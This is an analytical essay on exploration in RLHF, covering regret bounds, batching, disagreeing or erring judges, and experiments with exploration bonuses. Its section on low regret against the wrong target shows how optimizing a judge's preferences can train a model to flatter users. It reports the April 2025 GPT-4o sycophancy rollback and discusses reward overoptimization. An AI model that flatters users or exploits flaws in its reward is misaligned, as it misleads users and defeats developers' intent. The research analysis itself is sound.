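Suppose one opening word leads to an answer with reward 1 in 10% of cases and reward 0 otherwise, while another always leads to an answer with reward 0.5. At β = 1, π∗ shifts the odds toward the second word by a factor of 1.4. At β = 0.1, it shifts them toward the first by a factor of 15, because a policy that starts with that word can still steer toward the good continuation. If only a model's last layer is trained, it scores the opening word by a weighted sum of features, which may be unable to reproduce this kind of average over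 continuations. Foster and colleagues prove that in general no choice of weights can reproduce it, even when the reward is linear. Their algorithm that relies on per-token coverage therefore requires the assumption that such weights exist.

Training every layer makes the policy class much richer, but the bounds grow with the size of the class. A network with eight billion 16-bit weights has 2^(1.28 × 10^11) possible settings, so log|Π| in XPO's bound is about 9 × 10^10. With every other factor set to 1, the bound falls below 1 only after about 90 billion comparisons. The number of settings surely overstates how varied the policies are, since post-training usually changes a model only modestly. Foster and colleagues cite some evidence that networks behave almost linearly during post-training, which would make linear theory a fair approximation. But the features would then be the gradients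 with respect to all the weights, and their dimension d would be in the billions.

If the class does not contain the true reward, additional labels lead the learner to the best fit within the class, which may rank some responses wrongly. If a constant gap remains as a result, regret grows in proportion to T. A gap of 0.01, for example, adds 10,000 to the regret over a million rounds. The first step of the optimism argument is also no longer guaranteed, because the confidence set shrinks around the best fit, and once it excludes the true reward, the optimistic value of the best response can be lower than its actual reward.

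### Exact updates and large batches

The proofs assume that every update finds the exact optimum of its objective, so the starting point of training should not matter. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, found that it matters a great deal. They ran four rounds of RLHF on a 410-million-parameter Pythia model. In each round, the latest policy answered 1,000 prompts, a simulated judge compared its responses, and the researchers retrained a small reward model and the policy. Policies improved steadily when every round restarted from the original model. When each round continued from the previous round's policy, training went wrong in the second round and did not recover, with average true reward at or below zero in the third and fourth.

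Wolf and colleagues attribute the failure to a loss of variety in the policy's responses, which leaves later training with few distinct responses to learn from. The KL penalty probably contributed too, because in the continued runs it measured distance from the latest starting point instead of the original model. In either case, the theory describes a policy trained this way poorly, because its π_{t+1} depends only on the data and a fixed π_ref.

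Many of the proofs also let the learner update after every label, whereas iterative RLHF updates after each batch. For linear models, Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues showed that an optimistic learner can wait to update until the determinant of V has grown by a fixed factor, which increases the regret bound by only a constant factor. If the learner updates each time the determinant doubles, the limit on the determinant allows at most d·log₂(1 + T/d) updates. With a million labels, that is 166 updates for ten features and about 10,000 for 1,000 features, or one per 100 labels on average in the latter case. Wolf and colleagues used four rounds, and the experiments with XPO and SELM used three.

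Within a batch, the learner can use V to avoid redundant comparisons, but it cannot update its estimate of which responses are good. The difficulty is clearest in XPO, because each update commits to one optimistic guess. Suppose any of ten kinds of response might be the best and each candidate policy concentrates on one kind. Three updates can then test at most three kinds, whether a batch has a hundred labels or a hundred thousand. A less concentrated policy could test several kinds at once.

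With good coverage, few batches are enough. The theorem of Zhao and colleagues requires only two, and the experiment by Lanchantin and colleagues with occasional refreshes is consistent with this. For models that already produce good responses fairly often, batching therefore seems a smaller problem than inexact optimization. Batching is more serious when the best responses are rare, which is also when optimism is supposed to help.

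### Judges who disagree

The Bradley–Terry model assumes one fixed reward behind every label. Real labels come from many people, and increasingly from AI models, whose standards differ. OpenAI acknowledged in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that no single default personality could suit the preferences of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users.

Pooling judges with different preferences can produce preferences that none of them has. Suppose a third of the judges rank three responses A, B, C from best to worst, a third rank them B, C, A, and a third rank them C, A, B. Each judge is consistent, but two-thirds prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. Bounds that assume the Bradley–Terry model do not apply to such a cycle. Objectives based on a Nash equilibrium still apply, but they do not aim to give each group the response it likes best.

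Even without a cycle, the fitted reward may not reflect how much people care. If 60% of judges give response A a reward 3 higher than B, and the other 40% give B a reward 6 higher than A, then A wins 57% of comparisons. The fitted reward is therefore higher for A, although the average reward is 0.6 higher for B. Strong preferences affect the result little more than moderate ones because win probabilities level off as the reward gap grows. A regret bound would guarantee that the learner had found the response that wins most often, but not that this is the right way to combine the judges' preferences. Averaging rewards across people also has problems.

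### Judges who err

*Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (Shi, Liang and colleagues, 2026) studies a simpler kind of disagreement, in which several judges deviate from one correct preference. In each round, M judges compare a response from the learner with one from a fixed reference policy. Each judge's probability of preferring the learner's response may differ from the correct probability, and the deviations can depend on what the learner has done so far, but each judge's absolute deviations must add up to at most ω over the T rounds. Regret is the loss in win probability against the reference policy, computed with the correct preferences.

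Shi and colleagues prove that regret must be at least of order

max( √(T/M), ω ),

up to logarithmic factors. More judges reduce the first term by averaging out noise. They do nothing for the second, because the judges can all deviate in the same direction.

A simple case shows why the second term is unavoidable. One response should beat the reference policy's response 51% of the time and another should beat it 50% of the time, but every judge chooses the winner by flipping a fair coin. The coin's probability is off by 0.01 in each round where the learner gives the better response, so the deviations add up to at most 100 over 10,000 rounds. The labels carry no information about which response is better, and a learner that picks the worse one half the time has a regret of 50.

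The algorithm that Shi and colleagues propose has a regret of order √(T/M) + ω, apart from factors for the number of features. This form of the bound applies when the effect of each action on the state is known, as it is for a language model, where each token is added to the text. A standard optimistic learner pools all the labels, fits a reward by least squares and uses a confidence set wide enough for random noise but not for systematic error. It can do much worse, with a regret at least of order min(ω√T, T) on some problems. The table assumes T = 10,000 and M = 4 and leaves out constants, logarithms and the number of features.

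| Average deviation per label | ω | Proposed algorithm, √(T/M) + ω | Standard optimism in a bad case, min(ω√T, T) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 1 | 51 | 100 |
| 0.001 | 10 | 60 | 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 150 | 10,000 |

In the last row, an average error of one percentage point is enough to stop the standard learner from improving at all. The errors pull the fitted reward away from the truth, so the true preferences fall outside the confidence set and the learner keeps choosing responses that only seem promising. Widening the confidence set by ω would bring the true preferences back inside. But in the regret bound, the width multiplies a term that grows like √T, so the guarantee would still be of order ω√T.

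Shi and colleagues give less weight to comparisons the learner was very uncertain about, because few other labels counteract a wrong label there. This conflicts with optimism, which deliberately seeks out uncertain comparisons and so collects labels where errors do the most harm.

The guarantee requires a known upper limit on ω in advance. If the true ω is larger, only the trivial bound of T remains. The error allowed per label also shrinks as the run gets longer. With four judges, ω exceeds the noise term once the average deviation passes 0.005 over 10,000 rounds, or 0.0005 over a million. A persistent bias of fixed size makes ω grow in proportion to T, and no algorithm can then guarantee that the average regret shrinks to zero. The paper defines regret by a single correct preference, so it leaves genuine differences in values to future work.

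### Low regret against the wrong target

Shi and colleagues can define regret by the correct preferences because their theorem limits how far the judges' preferences can differ from them. The other bounds use r∗, the reward that reproduces the judge's choices. If the judge systematically prefers something the developer does not want, r∗ includes that preference, and a learner with low regret will satisfy it.

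Suppose a user's plan has a serious flaw, and one response points it out while another praises the plan. The developer values the honest response at 1 and the flattering one at 0, but the judge's choices imply rewards of 1 and 1.5, respectively.

| Policy, with β = 0.1 and both responses equally likely under π_ref | Value to the developer | KL-regularized gap under r∗ |
|---|---|---|
| π∗: flattering 99.3% of the time | 0.007 | 0 |
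| reference: each half the time | 0.5 | 0.18 |
| always honest | 1 | 0.50 |

The suboptimality gap ranks the policies in exactly the wrong order. An honest model would add 5,000 to the regret over 10,000 rounds, so any algorithm with a sublinear regret bound must learn to flatter users, and algorithms that learn faster will start flattering sooner.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a similar case from April 2025, in which an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, made it flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel anger and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on April 25 and began to withdraw it three days later. Among other changes, the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In its early assessment, OpenAI said that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal,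 which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user ratings can favor agreeable answers.

The problem did not show up in the usual measurements, as both OpenAI's automated evaluations and a trial with a small share of users looked good. Such trials track ratings, usage and side-by-side comparisons, the last of which are the kind of data used to compute preference regret. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the users in the trial liked it.

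OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, discourages sycophancy. Fortune (2025) quoted Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, who found it concerning that OpenAI had deployed a model that "so clearly has different goals than they want for it." The episode shows that the preferences users express can differ from the behavior a developer intends, even in a widely used product, and that a win rate may not reveal the difference. It did not test any algorithm with a regret bound. Thumbs ratings grade single responses instead of comparing pairs, and several changes to the model happened at once.

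### Which errors exploration can correct

A learned reward can also differ from the judge's preferences, and training then exploits the difference, which is called overoptimization. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that the score under a fixed learned reward keeps rising during training, while the true reward rises only for a time and then often falls.

Defenders of exploration can reasonably reply that an overestimated response is dangerous mainly because nobody has compared it with any other response. A policy that favors the response will soon produce it, the judge will mark it down, and the next reward model will be more accurate, a process that optimism speeds up.

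The experiment by Wolf and colleagues supports the reply, although their loop had no exploration bonus. After the first round, the true reward fell below zero once the policy's KL divergence from the starting model exceeded about 200. After four rounds, with the policy restarted each time, the true reward stayed positive even at high divergence. Training the reward model on all comparisons so far worked best, partly because it had four times as much data by the last round. But a reward model trained only on the latest 1,000 comparisons also prevented the collapse, so using comparisons from the current policy helped too. Improvement slowed after the third round, and some overoptimization remained under every variant.

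This experiment used the same seven-billion-parameter model as both the judge and the measure of true reward, so any flaw in that model's preferences counted as correct behavior. The experiment shows that iteration brings a learned reward closer to the judge's preferences, but it cannot show whether those preferences were right.

More comparisons with the same judge do not correct the judge's errors. If a judge cannot see that some code has a security flaw, another 100,000 labels from that judge will narrow the confidence set around a reward that ignores security. The same is true of consequences that appear only after the comparison, such as the harm next month from advice that pleases a user today. Exploration is also limited to the prompts in the training set and to differences that the reward model's features can represent.

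Better exploration may even make an error in the judge's preferences more harmful. Suppose π_ref gives the flattering response only once in a million times and otherwise gives the honest one. A greedy learner may never generate the flattering response, and so may never get a label showing that the judge prefers it. An optimistic learner looks for rare responses that might score highly, so it finds this one and learns that the judge prefers it. The amount of harm then depends on the KL penalty. At β = 0.1, the judge's extra 0.5 in reward raises the response's probability to about 1 in 6,700. At β = 0.02, the optimal policy gives it almost every time.

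Correcting such errors requires information from a source that does not share them, because adding judges with the same blind spot only reduces noise. After withdrawing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to expert testers and block a release over problems with a model's behavior even when user trials look good.

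## What experiments on language models found

Nearly all experiments on exploration in RLHF use a model instead of a human as the judge. These experiments can show how many labels a method needs to produce responses the judge prefers, but they can't detect errors in the judge's preferences.

### Online updates and uncertain pairs

Asghari and colleagues compared four ways of training their nine-billion-parameter Gemma model on 200,000 prompts:

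| Method | Source of the responses | Updates | Pair that the judge sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| offline | initial model | reward model once, then policy | two random samples |
| periodic | latest retrained model | both retrain every 25,600 prompts | two random samples |
| online | current model | both, after every 64 prompts | two random samples out of sixteen |
| information-directed | current model | both, after every 64 prompts | the most uncertain pair among sixteen samples |

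The win rate is the average probability, over 1,000 new prompts, that the trained model's answer beats the initial model's. Both models answered by taking the most likely token at each step. The Gemini-based simulator that had supplied the training labels gave the probabilities.

Information-directed exploration needed fewer than 20,000 labels to match the win rate of offline training with 200,000. Periodic and online training also did much better than offline training. The tenfold reduction in labels reflects several changes, only one of which concerns uncertainty.

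Periodic training differs from offline training only in using fresh responses, so comparing them tests the argument about coverage. The benefit of fresh responses was already known. Asghari and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Tang and colleagues as evidence that online methods clearly outperform offline ones, and the experiment by Lanchantin and colleagues supports the same conclusion.

Besides updating more often, online training also trains the policy on the best and worst of the sixteen samples, as ranked by the reward model, which takes computation but no labels. Asghari and colleagues also add a small positive constant, the "affirmative nudge", to the training signal. Without it, performance eventually collapsed. The basic update raises the probability of the likely winner and lowers that of the likely loser with equal weight, and the nudge adds a slight upward push to both. This may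 counteract the tendency, also seen in DPO, for both responses to become less probable.

Only the step from online to information-directed training tests exploration. This step adds an ensemble of 100 reward heads and uses their disagreement to choose the pair of responses to compare. Asghari and colleagues plot a separate curve for each method and conclude that online learning and uncertainty-guided exploration each bring enormous gains. However, the tenfold figure is for the combined effect of both.

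### A rule that is not optimistic

Sixteen samples make 120 possible pairs. For each pair, every head predicts the probability that one response beats the other, and the judge labels the pair with the largest variance across heads. If every head predicts 50%, the variance is zero, even though the label would be random. The rule therefore selects pairs because the learner lacks knowledge about them, not because their labels are random.

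The rule also does not depend on whether either response is good, so it is a pure uncertainty rule, like the one in Active Preference Optimization, and not a form of optimism. Unlike that rule, it measures disagreement about the win probability instead of the reward. Because the logistic curve flattens for large reward differences, it tends to select pairs whose rewards are closer together.

One prompt in the paper asks whether a remark about water in food expresses negative or positive sentiment. By this measure, the most informative pair of sampled answers is "positive" and "Neutral." The least informative pair is "Positive." and "Positive sentiment," and random selection can easily waste a label on paraphrases like these.

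Exploration stays close to the model's existing behavior because all sixteen samples for each prompt come from the current policy, which draws each token from its five most likely candidates. A response with probability one in a million would turn up about once in 60,000 prompts. The experiment shows that uncertainty can make labels more useful when good responses are already fairly common, but it doesn't test the theorems in which passive exploration fails because the best response is extremely rare.

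The simulator also makes the experiment an easier test of the theory than human judgment would. Its labels follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, and because the same simulator is used to train and score the models, a method that learns its quirks faster gets a higher win rate. However, the simulator is much larger than the learner's reward model, so the setup does not guarantee that the learner can represent the true reward.

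### The thousandfold projection

Asghari and colleagues expect one million labels with their method to match one billion offline labels. This is an extrapolation from runs with at most 200,000 labels. They fitted each method's win rate after n labels with the curve

w(n) = 1 − 0.5·(n/a)^(−b),

where a and b are constants for that method. For offline training, the projection reaches 5,000 times beyond the data.

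Small changes in the fitted exponents greatly affect a projection this far beyond the measured data. In the measured match, 20,000 exploratory labels were equivalent to 200,000 offline labels, and in the projected one, a million are equivalent to a billion. Together, these imply that the equivalent number of offline labels grows as the number of exploratory labels raised to the power 2.2. If the power were 1.5, starting from the same measured match, the gain at a million labels would be about 70-fold instead of 1,000-fold.

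The curve also assumes that every method's win rate approaches 100%. Under the Bradley–Terry model, even the best possible response beats the initial model's response with a probability below one. If the best policy's average win rate were 90%, the curves would have to flatten at or below 90%, and the fit would be wrong in the range the projection depends on.

A growing gain is still plausible. The saving in labels would stay a constant factor if the gap shrank like 1/√T for both methods, but offline training may improve more slowly, or stop improving, because its data never include responses much better than the initial model's. Asghari and colleagues also cite 2024 work that found only insignificant gains from adding large amounts of preference data to standard RLHF.

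### Low regret and poor training data

*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the rules that minimize regret also collect the best training data. It used a pool of 30 open models with 0.5 to 671 billion parameters. Each model answered about 60,000 prompts. For each prompt, a selection rule then picked two of the 30 responses, using where necessary an ensemble of 20 reward heads that was updated after every 64 prompts. The judge, Qwen 3 235B, rated responses from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, truthfulness, honesty and instruction following, and the response with the higher average was labeled as preferred.

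The rules fall into three groups. The simple heuristics use no uncertainty:

- Random picks any two responses.
- UltraFeedback pairs the best of four random responses with one of the other three.
- MaxMin has the judge rate all 30 responses and takes the best and the worst.
- DeltaQwen always prefers a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model to a 0.6-billion-parameter one, without asking the judge.

Three rules come from the literature on dueling bandits. InfoMax picks the most uncertain pair, like Saha's Maximum-Informative-Pair but without first discarding responses that can't be the best. Double Thompson sampling (DTS) makes two random draws from the plausible rewards and picks the best response under each. MaxMinLCB picks the response with the highest worst-case chance of winning and pairs it with the opponent against which that chance is lowest.

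Melikidze and colleagues added two rules designed to pair responses that differ greatly in quality. DRTS takes the best response under one random draw and the worst under another. DeltaUCB picks the pair with the highest optimistic win probability, so it applies optimism to the difference between two responses rather than to the quality of either.

The published scores are enough to calculate regret within the pool. The best of the 30 responses averages 4.93, and a rule's regret is 4.93 minus the average score of the two responses it picks. The last two columns show the gain from training an eight-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model on the resulting pairs, as a DPO policy and as a reward model.

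| Rule | Regret per round | Winner's score minus loser's | DPO model | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaxMinLCB | 0.15 | 0.18 | +0.016 | +0.230 |
| DTS | 0.21 | 0.27 | +0.023 | +0.224 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.65 | 0.94 | +0.036 | +0.287 |
| Random | 0.88 | 0.96 | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| DeltaQwen | 1.19 | 1.63 | +0.137 | +0.100 |
| InfoMax | 1.51 | 0.51 | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| DeltaUCB | 1.52 | 2.59 | +0.120 | +0.339 |
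| DRTS | 1.57 | 2.78 | +0.127 | +0.312 |
| MaxMin | 1.66 | 3.32 | +0.111 | +0.318 |

The DPO column is the average score on four benchmarks, where the untrained model scores 0.506 out of 1. The reward-model column is the score on RewardBench 2, where the untrained model scores 0.290. Melikidze and colleagues treat a difference as significant if it is at least 0.008 in the DPO column or 0.02 in the reward-model column.

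As their guarantees imply, MaxMinLCB and DTS found excellent responses and kept picking them, but DPO gained at most half as much from their data as from random pairs. A no-regret rule has to stop showing the judge bad responses, so it ends up comparing one excellent response with another. DPO then raises the probability of one and lowers that of the other based on a small difference in score that may be due to chance.

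In bandit theory this is harmless, because the learner keeps its reward estimate and uses it to choose the next response. Melikidze and colleagues discard the ensemble and train a new model on only the pairs. Their experiment therefore measures how much another model can learn from the data, which regret bounds do not cover.

High regret isn't sufficient either. InfoMax has about the same regret as DeltaUCB, but its winners and losers are both mediocre. InfoMax favored small, older models, whose erratic quality made the ensemble uncertain. The difference in quality between winner and loser predicts the DPO results much better than regret does. A fresh set of runs with DRTS supports this. The full pool gave a gain of 0.112, the 15 largest models alone gave only 0.017, and the five largest and five smallest together gave 0.090.

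DPO did better with 5,000 to 10,000 pairs from DRTS or DeltaUCB than with 60,000 pairs from random selection or the bandit rules. But the method generates 30 responses per prompt, so it saves money mainly when labels are the expensive part.

Several details weaken the general case against bandit rules:

- When Melikidze and colleagues replaced DPO with IPO, an alternative loss for preference pairs, DTS gained 0.128 and random selection 0.123. With SimPO, another alternative, DTS gained 0.103 and random selection 0.166. MaxMinLCB gained only 0.007 with either.
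- AlpacaEval 2 dominates the average. On the other three benchmarks, DRTS gained 0.083, random selection 0.036 and DTS 0.019, so the order survives but the differences shrink.
- Five repetitions of the two new rules gave average gains of 0.114 for DRTS and 0.101 for DeltaUCB, somewhat below the figures in the table.

The results for reward models matter more for the theory, since uncertainty rules are meant to improve the reward estimate. InfoMax beat random selection by 0.019, just short of statistical significance.

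Asghari and colleagues found a clear benefit from a similar uncertainty rule, and the difference in training may explain why. In their pipeline, the judge's labels on uncertain pairs train the reward model, which then supplies high-contrast pairs to train the policy. DPO has to use the same pairs for both purposes. Their candidate answers also differ, because all sixteen are sampled from one improving model and don't include the erratic answers of a much weaker one. Nobody has tested these explanations separately.

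### Exploration bonuses against plain DPO

The experiments on exploration bonuses are smaller and more alike. They use models with seven or eight billion parameters, three rounds of training and a reward model as judge. Cen, Mei and colleagues tested VPO on summarization and ARC-Challenge science questions. Two later papers compare methods on equal terms. Li and colleagues compared their General Exploratory Bonus with XPO, SELM and VPO, and Zhang and colleagues compared their DEPO with XPO and with POPO, the method of Chen and colleagues.

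The table gives results after the third round, with the difference from plain online DPO in parentheses. Win rates are against the initial model on held-out prompts, except for AlpacaEval 2, which uses its own baseline and judge.

| Method | Li and colleagues: Llama 3 8B, win rate | Li and colleagues: Mistral 7B, win rate | Zhang and colleagues: Llama 3 8B, win rate | Zhang and colleagues: Llama 3 8B, AlpacaEval 2 |
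|---|---|---|---|---|
| online DPO | 73.1% | 78.4% | 72.5% | 36.1% |
| XPO | 72.4% (−0.7) | 79.7% (+1.3) | 72.9% (+0.4) | 38.2% (+2.1) |
| SELM | 74.2% (+1.1) | 77.6% (−0.9) | – | – |
| VPO | 71.6% (−1.5) | 78.6% (+0.2) | – | – |
| General Exploratory Bonus, three versions | 74.3–75.0% (+1.2 to +1.9) | 79.7–81.0% (+1.3 to +2.6) | – | – |
| POPO | – | – | 73.2% (+0.7) | 40.1% (+4.0) |
| DEPO | – | – | 74.1% (+1.6) | 41.6% (+5.4) |
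| Setup of DPO | same loop, no bonus | same loop, no bonus | same model, judge and sampling | same model, judge and sampling |

In the rerun by Li and colleagues, XPO, SELM and VPO each helped one of the two models and hurt the other. Differences of about one point are probably noise. In the original XPO experiment, the bonus raised the AlpacaEval 2 score from 27.3% to 29.4% and the score on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts, from 24.9% to 27.2%, but separate training runs could differ by three or four points on such benchmarks.

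In the original XPO experiment, plain DPO's accuracy on grade-school mathematics fell from 77.8% after the first round to 72.9% after the third, while XPO finished at 76.0%. This apparent benefit of XPO didn't recur in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, where DPO showed no such drop and finished at 77.4%.

In both papers, the proposed methods outperform plain DPO, which raises the question of whether plain DPO was well tuned. It used the same settings as the bonus methods, which is fair in one respect, but the bonus methods had an additional weight to tune. Trying several weights favors them even if the bonus has no effect. If results have a standard deviation of one point between runs, the best of four runs is expected to score about one point above average.

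Zhang and colleagues tried four bonus weights for DEPO, which gave win rates of 72.2%, 73.5%, 74.1% and 72.4% on the held-out prompts. The table above includes only the best of these, 74.1%. The average of the four is about 73.1%, slightly below POPO, and two of them are below plain DPO. With the smallest weight, a tenth of the default, DEPO should behave almost like DPO, but its average reward was −3.89, against −2.36 for DPO. Either the runs vary by more than the published spreads, or the setups differ in some other way.

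Plain DPO also improves with better pairs. In the original XPO experiment, a model trained without a bonus on the best and worst of eight responses per prompt, following the recipe of Dong and colleagues, scored 31.7% on AlpacaEval 2, higher than XPO. It scored 23.1% on Arena-Hard, lower than XPO. XPO used only two responses per prompt, a quarter as many. As in the experiment with the 30 models, the choice of pairs may matter at least as much as the loss.

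*Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (2026) compares DENPO with XPO and with INPO, which doesn't assume that preferences come from a reward. All three trained Llama 3 8B Instruct for three rounds on 20,000 prompts each. XPO raised the Arena-Hard score from 36.4% to 45.3%, with a spread of 2.6 points. DENPO beat INPO at its default settings by 4.3 points on Arena-Hard, and by 4.6 and 2.1 points on AlpacaEval 2 with two different judge models. The experiment had no plain DPO baseline, so it can't show how much of XPO's 8.9-point gain came from online training and how much from its exploration bonus.

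### Tests of particular theoretical claims

The strongest theoretical argument for a bonus concerns good responses that the reference policy rarely gives. Li and colleagues came closest to testing this argument, using mathematics problems whose answers a program could check. They started from about 17,000 problems and removed the 5,000 that Qwen2.5-7B had solved within two attempts. They trained on the rest, pairing one correct answer with one wrong one. The table shows how often at least one of sixteen attempts succeeded.

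| Test set | DPO | General Exploratory Bonus, three versions |
|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 89.8% | 92.8–93.0% |
| OlympiadBench | 57.8% | 64.6–65.8% |
| AIME 2025 | 23.2% | 28.2–29.5% |

The gains are larger than in ordinary chat training, as the theory predicts. OlympiadBench is better evidence than AIME, where six points correspond to only about two of the 30 problems. The correct answers needn't have been very rare, though. The filter keeps a problem if the model fails it twice in a row, which happens 49% of the time for a problem it solves 30% of the time. By comparison, the good response in the theoretical example at β = 0.01 has a probability of one in 268,000.

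The version of the bonus that uses −π did about as well as the other two, but it is also unclear how it could work. The probability π is practically zero for long responses, so the bonus would have almost no effect on training unless the implementation rescales these probabilities, for instance by averaging over tokens.

Li and colleagues also tested their claim that, with a penalty other than the usual KL divergence, an uncalibrated bonus pulls the policy back toward the reference. With the Hellinger distance, adding the bonus lowered the win rate by 1.2 points for Mistral and 2.9 for Llama. With forward KL, it lowered the win rate by 3.6 points for Mistral but raised it by 0.6 for Llama. Three of the four results agree with the claim.

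Another experiment bears on the choice of opponent. XPO's theorem pairs each new response with one from the reference policy, whereas Li and Yan and Chen and colleagues recommend an opponent that improves. Zhang and colleagues ran DEPO with two sampling schemes and obtained these results on general prompts after three rounds:

| Source of the two responses | Win rate | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
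| current policy twice | 92.5% | 0.21 |
| previous policy and initial model | 91.7% | −2.63 |

The win rates are nearly equal, but the rewards differ by almost three. This fits the argument that a weak opponent makes comparisons too easy and that win rates saturate against it. The comparison doesn't isolate a single change, since the second scheme also takes its stronger response from an older policy. Zhang and colleagues used the first scheme for every method in their main comparison, so their XPO results don't test the algorithm that XPO's theorem covers.

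They also varied β, adjusting the bonus weight to match. DEPO's win rate on general prompts was 92.3% at β = 0.1, 92.8% at β = 0.03 and 92.1% at β = 0.01. As β falls from 0.1 to 0.01, the factor exp(1/β) in some bounds for passive exploration grows about 10^39-fold. The sweep did not include plain DPO, so it doesn't show whether a small β harms passive exploration in practice.

To show that DEPO explores more broadly than DPO, Zhang and colleagues measured how evenly the compared pairs cover 512 feature directions. They report an effective dimension of 73% of the maximum for DPO and 81% for DEPO, and that the ten strongest directions hold 69% of the variation for DPO and 59% for DEPO. These figures contradict each other. If ten directions hold 69% of the variation, the effective dimension by the paper's formula can't exceed 10/0.69², or about 21 of 512 (4%). The measurements therefore aren't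 evidence that DEPO explores more broadly.

DEPO's best result comes from programming, where test cases, rather than another model's judgment, determine which of two programs is labeled better. On the easy, medium and hard parts of LiveCodeBench, DEPO solved 62.5%, 18.8% and 9.7% of problems, compared with 57.6%, 14.5% and 8.7% for DPO. XPO and POPO were less than a point above DPO on each part. But DEPO's measure of uncertainty barely affects training in the practical version, so it's hard to see how it could account for gains of four or five points on the easy and medium parts.

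### The suboptimality gap remains unmeasured

None of these experiments measured J(π∗) − J(π̂), because nobody knows the best policy for a language model. A win rate of 92.8% against the initial model could be close to the best possible or far below it. Regret is easy to calculate within the pool of 30 responses because the judge rated all of them, but a language model can write far more responses than anyone can rate.

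A simulated judge makes part of the problem easier, because the true reward is a known function and only the search for high-reward responses is hard. Experimenters could at least get a lower bound on the gap. They could draw 64 responses to each prompt from the reference policy, keep the one that the simulator scores highest, and subtract from its score β times the procedure's KL divergence from the reference policy, which is at most about 3.2. If the result exceeded the trained model's regularized value, the trained model would fall short of the optimum by at least the difference. If it didn't, there might still be better responses too rare to appear among 64 samples.

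The experiments are also too small to test the rates in the theorems. The largest run here used 200,000 labels. With 1,000 features, the d/√T bound requires 10^8 labels, 500 times as many, for an average gap of 0.1.
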